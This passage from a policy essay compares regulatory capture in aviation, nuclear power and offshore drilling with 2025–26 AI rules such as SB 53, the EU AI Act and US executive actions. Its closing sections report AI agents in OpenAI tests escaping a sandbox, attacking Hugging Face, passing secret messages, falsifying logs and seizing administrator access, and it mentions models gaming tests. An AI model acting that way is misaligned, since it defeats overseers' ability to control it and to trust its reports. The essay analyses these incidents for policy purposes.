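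Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that everyone understands a circulated bill to be what its sponsor is asking for, so a weak bill becomes the starting point for any compromise.

On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document. He agreed that the override was too broad but said the company's position on regulation had not changed, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He plans to join the lobbying in person.

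The draft shows an attempt at capture, but the episode doesn't prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, because no policy has changed and the public reaction may lead to a stronger text. The attempt also went in the opposite direction from the one that critics of Anthropic usually allege. The provisions protect a developer from the government, and none of them shuts out a small competitor. Hashim attributes this to the company's recent experience as the target of a capricious administration. That motive is understandable, but the provisions would still leave the public with a weaker law.

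It also means the division into two camps is too simple. The same company can pay for a campaign for safeguards and draft a bill that makes them hard to use. Anyone looking for capture has to read each provision separately, whoever proposed it.

### Relief from antitrust law

In September 2026, critics also complained that AI companies were seeking relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Either kind of motive could explain such a request. In Gan's race model, a common limit reduces the danger most, but an agreement among the leading developers to slow down together might be illegal. Developers who sincerely wanted to slow down together would therefore need some legal assurance that they could.

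Developers who wanted higher prices would like the same assurance. An agreement to hold back a powerful model for safety testing also keeps a better product off the market, and outsiders may not be able to tell which purpose it serves. A narrow exemption would reduce this problem. It could, for instance, cover only published safety agreements and let an antitrust agency reject them. If the government set the pace of development, the companies wouldn't need an agreement, but they would have a strong reason to lobby over the pace.

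### How often influence changed a rule

Nobody has measured how often AI companies have changed the content of a rule, or in which direction. The closest thing to a documented case is California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic proposed changes, legislators amended the bill, and Amodei then wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic's request helped change the text, but supporters of the bill could disagree about whether the amendments served the public. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody found out how the amended law would have worked.

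Tran and colleagues summarise research on other federal rules, which has mixed results. Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love studied 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text didn't change in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cite comments to reject them, because this helps them defend the rule in court. Studies that use software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules find only weak links, if any.

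To measure capture in AI policy properly, researchers would need successive drafts of each law, a record of what each company asked for, and reviewers who rate every change without knowing who requested it. They would still miss private conversations that stopped a clause from being written. They would also have to guess what legislators would have done without the lobbying, since a government may agree with a company for its own reasons.

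This leaves w and m in the formula poorly constrained. The interviews and the leaked draft are good reasons to expect pressure towards weak rules and to scrutinize any override of state laws, but they don't show how often the pressure succeeds. The lobbying record is consistent with giving a strict law either a 30% or a 60% chance of working.

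## What happened in aviation, nuclear power and other regulated industries

The lobbying record for AI covers only a few years, but aviation, nuclear power and offshore drilling have had regulators for decades, and official investigators examined the regulators' files after each disaster. This history is relevant to both w and m in the formula because it can show whether people were safer with an industry-influenced regulator than they would have been with none.

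### Regulating prices and regulating safety

The best-known cases of capture come from economic regulation, in which officials control prices and decide who may enter a market. Safety regulation limits how dangerous a product or workplace may be. Companies often welcome economic regulation and resist safety rules. An airline profits from a rule that keeps rivals out, so a captured economic regulator enforces the rule eagerly and passengers pay higher fares. Safety rules mostly cost the airline money, so a captured safety regulator tends to be lenient. The public may still be better off with a lenient safety regulator than with none, but it would be better off without an economic regulator that serves the industry.

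The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which American airlines could fly the major routes between states. Congress set up the system in 1938 and gave certificates to the 16 airlines already flying those routes. Over the next 40 years, the CAB did not let any other airline in. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, from the 1970s, counted 79 airlines that had applied since 1950, many offering lower fares, while the market had grown to more than 240 times its 1938 size. Congress's auditor, GAO (1981), wrote that the board had "scrupulously protected airlines from competition".

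Passengers could see the cost of federal regulation in California and Texas, where airlines that flew only within the state were outside the Civil Aeronautics Board's control and charged roughly half as much for flights of similar length. Congress passed a law in 1978 to end the controls, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The median fare fell by almost 40% between 1980 and 2005, according to GAO's *Airline Deregulation*, though better aircraft would have lowered fares somewhat in any case. Several of the older airlines went bankrupt and ended their pension plans.

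Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closer than any other American agency to meeting their test for capture, but they say nobody has really proved that the airlines' own actions caused the policy. Other classic cases are weaker. Historians often quote an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president to use the new Interstate Commerce Commission instead of trying to abolish it. The letter shows only what Olney expected the commission to become. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed the existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and manufacturers wanted the same decision, because it kept costs down and reception clear.

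A licence for frontier AI would be a safety rule that also controlled who could enter the market. The Civil Aeronautics Board shows what can happen to the control of entry, but safety regulators are a better guide to what can happen to the safety rules.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

From 1958 a separate agency, now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wrote the safety rules for American aviation, so Congress could abolish the CAB without touching them. Flying kept getting safer at about the same rate as before. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight, as MIT News' *Study* reports:

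| Period | Boardings for each death | Deaths per billion boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | 2,860 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 1,330 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 770 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 127 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 73 |

Barnett credits better technology, extensive training and the work of regulators for the fall in the death rate, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Four billion boardings a year would result in about 290 deaths at the latest rate and about 11,400 at the 1968–1977 rate. Even if regulators around the world deserve only 5% of the credit for the difference, they save more than 550 lives a year.

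Differences between countries also suggest that technology isn't the whole explanation. Countries with the worst records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in 2018–2022 as countries with the best, although airlines in both groups fly mostly the same makes of aircraft. Stricter oversight probably accounts for some of the gap, but richer countries also have better airports, flight schools and maintenance.

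The FAA's worst failure came during this long improvement. Boeing fitted its new 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. In October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

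The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work because it lacked the staff, and often the expertise, to do it all itself. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames "grossly insufficient oversight" and calls it a result of regulatory capture. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, so it isn't neutral. But Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification complied with the rules, which the committee took as proof that the rules were faulty.

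The case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test than the CAB does, because Boeing's aim is on record. It wanted regulators to agree that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised one airline $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. But the failure was partly due to deception. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. A regulator that depends on a company for its facts can make the same mistake without being captured.

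The FAA's conduct between the two crashes is harder to excuse. In December 2018 it estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and grounded the MAX only after the second crash, two days after China did.

Boeing put its direct costs at about $20 billion. In December 2020 Congress made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. These changes dealt more with design than with manufacturing, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

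A national safety record can also leave out harm caused by regulatory capture. Both aircraft crashed abroad, so the victims hardly appear in American statistics, although an American agency had certified the design. A country that licensed AI models for export could similarly endanger people in other countries, and its voters might be slow to notice.

### Nuclear power

Critics accuse the American nuclear regulator of being too close to the industry and of having nearly stopped the industry from building anything, and there is good evidence for both accusations.

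Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress thought these jobs conflicted, so it gave regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential inquiry, led by John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience first.

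In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected dangerous cracks in several reactors of the same type and drafted an order to shut one of them, Davis-Besse in Ohio, for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost of closing early.

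Yet the NRC approved no construction of a new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. The two it then approved, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The agency was only one cause. Demand for electricity had slowed after the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, many of them before the Three Mile Island accident. At Vogtle, construction mistakes and the main contractor's bankruptcy caused much of the overrun.

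Both accusations can be true, because the way officials get blamed can make an agency lenient to existing plants and forbidding to new ones without anyone having planned it. The owner of a running plant can show exactly what a shutdown would cost per day, and its managers talk to the agency constantly. A reactor that nobody has built has no customers to complain. Officials will be blamed if they approve it and it fails, but if they reject it, nobody holds them responsible for the electricity it would have supplied.

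Serious incidents at American reactors became much rarer after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and no accident at an American commercial reactor is known to have killed anyone through radiation. Safety improved partly because of a body the industry set up within months of the accident to inspect its own plants. Every owner knew that another meltdown anywhere could close all the plants, so each had a reason to want the others inspected.

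The total effect on safety is less clear, because much of the electricity came from coal instead. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution. Where excessive caution prevented a reactor that would have replaced a coal plant, it probably led to more deaths. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to work faster and to consider the benefits of nuclear power.

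### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them for the Treasury, and regulated the safety of their rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. The disaster cost BP, the well's operator, more than $60 billion.

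An inspector general soon reported that staff in a Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from companies, mostly before 2007, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. Such corruption was probably not the main problem. The presidential commission on the spill described an agency with too little money and too few people who understood deepwater drilling, as the industry moved into deeper water. In 1991 the MMS had proposed requiring companies to run a systematic programme for managing safety. After the industry objected, it left the programme voluntary, and it did not require one until after the explosion.

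That looks like corrosive capture, but Christopher Carrigan, whose research Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that voters and elected politicians also pushed the agency towards the industry and gave it aims that were hard to reconcile. Leases brought in revenue that safety delays would postpone. A regulator can therefore serve an industry because the government wants the money. If AI companies become a large source of tax revenue or military power, their regulator may face the same pressure from the government.

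The commission found that from 2004 to 2009, under the MMS, the death rate per hour worked among offshore workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The difference in regulators is a likely reason for the gap.

The government abolished the MMS and by 2011 had divided its work among three bodies, for leasing, revenue and safety. Moss and Carpenter give this as an example of replacing a regulator that is beyond repair, as France did with its medicines agency after a scandal over the drug Mediator. Deregulation would have made little sense, because the MMS had regulated too little. Replacement didn't end the pressure. The new safety bureau tightened its well-control rules in 2016, then relaxed some of them in 2019 after a change of president.

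### Whether the captured agencies raised the danger

Nobody can observe American aviation or drilling without a regulator, so the third column of this table is a judgment.

| Agency | What industry influence did | Danger compared with no regulator | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAB | Kept out new airlines | About the same | c |
| FAA | Weakened scrutiny of Boeing | Much lower | w, with a smaller r |
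| NRC | Delayed action at existing plants | Lower from reactors, perhaps higher from coal | w, with some m |
| MMS | Kept rules weak and inspectors few | Slightly lower or the same | Mostly toothless |

None of these cases clearly shows industry influence making the regulated activity more dangerous than it would have been with no rules. Nuclear power is the best candidate for regulation that backfired, but the harm there came from caution, not capture. Opponents who fear that strict AI rules would backfire therefore have better evidence in the NRC's treatment of new reactors than in the scandals at the FAA or the MMS. A comparable AI law would stop careful developers while reckless ones carried on elsewhere.

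Capture could still increase the danger through false assurance. Regulators in other countries relied heavily on the FAA's certificate for the MAX. Without it they might have examined the aircraft themselves, as the European agency insisted on doing after the crashes. A licence from a captured AI regulator might likewise persuade hospitals, armies and foreign governments to trust a model they would otherwise have tested, and such a licence belongs under m.

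In both the Davis-Besse and MAX cases, officials had a warning and the power to stop the company, but they waited. They knew that stopping it would have a cost, but they could only estimate the danger. Anthropic's draft bill would have written a similar imbalance into law. Legal power to stop a company is therefore not enough to make w high.

Some agencies resist capture better than others. Moss and Carpenter cite Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's finding that three American public health agencies stayed fairly independent of the industries they regulated, partly because they had built their own scientific expertise. The bureau that regulates gun dealers did much worse. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that mine inspectors became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters, and that political appointees affected enforcement separately from the industry. Michael Livermore and Richard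 Revesz want the White House office that reviews new rules to also review agencies' failures to act, which would suit cases like the two above.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People who want an FAA for AI usually have in mind aviation's recent safety record, in the last row of the aviation table. The first row, from before decades of improvement, is the relevant one for a danger that allows no second try. Flying became 39 times safer over about half a century because investigators repeatedly studied wreckage and regulators changed the rules. A mediocre regulator can eventually become excellent by learning from disasters, but a regulator meant to prevent existential catastrophe would have to be good enough at the start.

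Regulators of frontier AI could still learn from near misses if people report them, but the Boeing 737 MAX is a discouraging example. The House Transportation Committee describes how the Lion Air plane had the same fault on another flight the day before it crashed. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what was wrong, and the crew switched off the power to the part that was pushing the nose down. The captain's log entry left out that step, so the next crew didn't know about it. This happened even though aviation has about the best incident reporting of any industry.

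Regulators also learn less from near misses when the large failure differs in kind from the small ones. A model with hidden aims might behave well in tests in order to pass them, which an aircraft does not do. The closest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which regulators certified for years even though the cars' software recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they ran.

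AI also changes much faster than aircraft. Regulators first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth variation in 50 years. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers adjust their models almost weekly, and that some legal definitions of a frontier model missed the first "reasoning" models although these were plainly at the frontier. He would regulate companies instead of individual models. Offshore drilling is the most similar of the four cases, because its technology advanced faster than the agency's knowledge, and it also had the weakest regulator.

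Independent expertise is also scarcer in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. The FAA doesn't investigate its own failures, because crashes are investigated by a separate board that played no part in certifying the aircraft. Nuclear regulators could hire engineers trained by the navy or the universities. Much of the knowledge about the newest AI models is held by the companies that build them, and few outsiders have the computing power to check it. Dividing the work among several agencies is a common remedy for capture, but Moss and Carpenter warn that in highly complex industries it may leave each agency with less expertise and more dependent on insiders.

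Dickinson describes a cycle, from the printing press and the lift to the chatbot, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then pass laws that entrench the companies already in the market. So he prefers general laws that courts apply to whatever harm occurs. Such laws can make a company pay heavily, as BP did, which presumably makes others more careful. But they work only if someone survives to sue and the company can afford the damages. His examples are also mostly technologies whose dangers people exaggerated, just as this section's are mostly regulators that failed.

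Famous failures can't show how often regulators fail, because the worst agencies are more likely to become famous and those that quietly prevent disasters may never be written about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 agencies out of 100 are so captured that the public would be better off without them. If half of those end in a notorious scandal, as do 5% of the other 90, there would be on average 5 scandals from the captured agencies and 4.5 from the rest. More than half of the famous cases would then involve the worst kind of capture, although only a tenth of agencies suffer from it.

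The four cases therefore can't provide a value for w or m. They are evidence against the assumption that a captured safety regulator must be worse than none, which anyone who opposes strict AI rules solely because of capture has to defend. They are weaker evidence for strict AI rules, because in aviation, the strongest success among them, regulators had decades of survivable accidents to learn from.

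## AI rules in force in 2025 and 2026

Regulators of frontier AI have had about a year and one serious incident to test their rules, while aviation regulators had decades of crashes to learn from. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and hacked another company. California had a transparency law in force then, and the European Union had a stricter law that it could not yet enforce. The US federal government had held back several models in June without publishing any standard for doing so.

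### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million the year before. They have to:

- publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it
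- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including how far outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's draft federal bill later used the same figures.

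The law lets each company decide the content of its framework. It sets no maximum level of risk and requires no official approval. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law classes as large.

The threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting the work into stages. But as algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

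New York's RAISE Act is similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said companies would have 72 hours to report an incident and would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, so its effects can't be judged yet. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

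California has built part of a system for independent AI audits. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets criteria for independent AI verifiers and another that creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained that California was creating a separate regime, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers to have their precautions against catastrophe audited. Another law from the same session requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

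### A year of SB 53

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing test procedures into a statute, but a weaker one against a power to stop a dangerous model, because such a power doesn't go out of date when the models change.

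*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the bargain behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, and in return it gets evidence it can use to check the companies and to write better laws later. The report describes the law as a critical first step. It also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

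The later careers of three people who worked on the same report illustrate how few are qualified to do the checking. One co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who studied how agencies stay independent of industry, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

The best test so far of whether companies follow their own frameworks comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promised to put each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI then published no tiers for its next three major releases.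 OpenAI had assessed those models under an older internal framework, which has no category for loss of control.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complied, and describes the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. It also disputed a similar accusation in February (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke a promise it had worded itself, about the danger that matters most here. Before SB 53, breaking such a promise would have been embarrassing but legal in itself, so the law has achieved something. It has also given companies a reason to promise less, and they can change their frameworks whenever they like, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

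Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that SB 53 would be hard to enforce. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Few whistleblowers may come forward, because late amendments limited protection to employees in critical safety roles, according to the San Francisco Public Press. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the local news site Mission Local reports.

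### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power over frontier models than SB 53 does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, protect them from theft, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, but Meta refused.

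Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

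This is strict regulation by the definition used here, because the Commission can stop the release of a model. But a developer doesn't need permission beforehand, so the Commission has to find problems after the model goes on sale. That suits faults that appear gradually in use, but does much less about a model that is dangerous from the first day, or before anyone outside the company has access.

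In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed duties for "high-risk" systems. The term refers to AI in sensitive uses, such as choosing whom to hire or running a medical device, not to models that might escape human control. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
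| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same duties for models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delays of 16 and 12 months may well show that business can get European rules postponed, but the delayed rules have little to do with existential risk. The EU has at least kept the duties on general-purpose developers, and in Laufer and colleagues' model, duties on those developers alone never backfire.

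By December 2026 the Commission's enforcement powers had been in force for four months, too short a time to tell whether it will use them against a large American company. The chance that the rules work, w, depends on whether it does.

### Federal control without published rules

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and then design a framework under which developers could volunteer their unreleased models for review. The government would get access up to 30 days before release.

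The order says it doesn't authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers this the most important clause in the text. The legal site Just Security adds that the courts would soon have blocked a compulsory permit system, because the order cited no statute that allows one.

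On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The statute behind those controls was written for another purpose. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Ramzanali and Lenhart say that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

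In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also describes it this way, and reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

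The main advantage of this system is speed. Ten days passed between the order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. Under a licensing law with hearings and appeals, officials might act no faster than those who dealt with Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX. Anyone who expects a model to become dangerous within days of its release has reason to want something like the June directive available.

Outsiders can't tell whether the directive did any good, because the cyberattack test is classified, the framework is unpublished, and the companies and officials settled the June restrictions in private. The public doesn't know exactly what the government feared, what changed during the 19 days, or why it considered the models acceptable at the end. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based" and said the government hadn't hired the experts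 it needed, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Anthropic had to withdraw its models, while OpenAI only had to limit who got a new one first. Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous, or the administration may have disliked Anthropic more. Officials may also have learned from the first attempt, which the Brennan Center (2026) described as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of the models. Published criteria would help people tell these explanations apart. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns against blocking models to extract political concessions and prefers the voluntary testing that a Commerce Department centre already does.

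No public evidence proves that the government asked for such concessions. Even if it never did, the system would have a bad effect, because a company that doesn't know the criteria can either make its models safer or try to please the White House, and the second is probably cheaper. This lowers w in the formula. It also raises m, the chance of backfiring, if an administration approves models from careless companies that support it and holds back models from careful companies that criticize it.

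Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less stable, transparent and accountable than a statute. A president can impose a restriction in ten days and drop it just as quickly. In late September, according to WilmerHale, the heads of the leading AI companies met President Trump to endorse a system in which the industry mostly regulates itself.

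Export controls are also poorly suited to existential risk because they limit who may use a model, and a model that escapes its developer's control could cause harm even if no customer used it.

### Which rules covered the Hugging Face attack

While the government was deciding who could buy GPT-5.6, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in a supposedly sealed environment. Agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI named a version of GPT-5.6 as one of the models involved.

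Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets. No injuries were reported. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar but separate breakouts soon afterwards.

| Rule | Did it cover the attack? | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to report incidents | State officials said no | OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily |
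| EU AI Act | Unclear for models still in testing | The Commission had no power to fine developers until August |
| Federal limits on GPT-5.6 | No, they concerned customers | Nothing |
| California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance | The attorney general says yes | A lawsuit in November |

A state emergency official told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require a death, an injury or actual catastrophic harm, so near misses don't have to be reported under those three.

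The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED leaves this category out of its summary and says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later found that agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs.

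So SB 53 arguably did require a report. OpenAI could reply that the deception didn't materially raise the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a court might agree. The official spoke about two weeks before the investigators published their findings, and had to judge from what the company had already disclosed. Incident reporting generally has this weakness when the company decides what counts as an incident.

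In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Under the proposal, described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face incident. It wouldn't obviously cover agents that attack only their own developer's systems. The attorney general says OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's systems, gaining administrator-level access to critical ones. For existential risk, attacks on the developer are probably more important to report, because a model acting to avoid correction would start with the people able to correct it.

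#### The lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were secure while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

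OpenAI answered that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed and independent reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has tested the lawsuit's allegations. Still, the figure of 80 came out because a public official asked for it. That is the best evidence so far that voluntary disclosure leaves out a great deal, and that a government with legal powers can get some of what is missing.

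The complaint's title page cites unfair competition and nuisance law, which apply to any business. Dickinson prefers this approach, and it let California act without waiting for a new statute. The penalties are small, however, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). It could be much higher if the court counted every customer whom a misleading statement reached. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

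The court orders he seeks matter more than the money. If a judge told OpenAI how to contain its tests, the judge would be imposing strict regulation on one company, at least four months after the attack and without any technical staff. The competition claim depends partly on what OpenAI promised, because a company that had made no assurances to the public would be harder to sue for misleading it.

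When California attorney general Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company in 2025, he required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report in Politico. OpenAI's agreement with the state was binding and specific to the company, but it didn't prevent the Hugging Face hack.

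### What a strict law could have changed

Requiring a licence to release models would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were running in a test and OpenAI hadn't released them. To prevent it, a law would have had to cover what a developer does with a model before release, but most proposals for an "FDA for AI" focus on the release.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, came closer. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass casualties or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut a model down. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who criticised Anthropic's draft bill, says it would have let the state start mandatory audits. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that a law limited to the largest models could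 give the public a false sense of security.

Wiener's claim is legally plausible, but the bill might not have stopped the agents. An annual audit might have found the weak point in the test environment, or it might have taken place six months too early. A shutdown switch helps only if someone knows to use it, and according to the complaint, OpenAI's own account is that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

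Earlier reports would have given officials a better chance. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. If it had been required to report this within 15 days, the state would have known by mid-June, several weeks before the attack. But California's Office of Emergency Services didn't have the staff to recognize that an odd pattern in a company's logs was urgent, and the state didn't have the authority to halt the tests.

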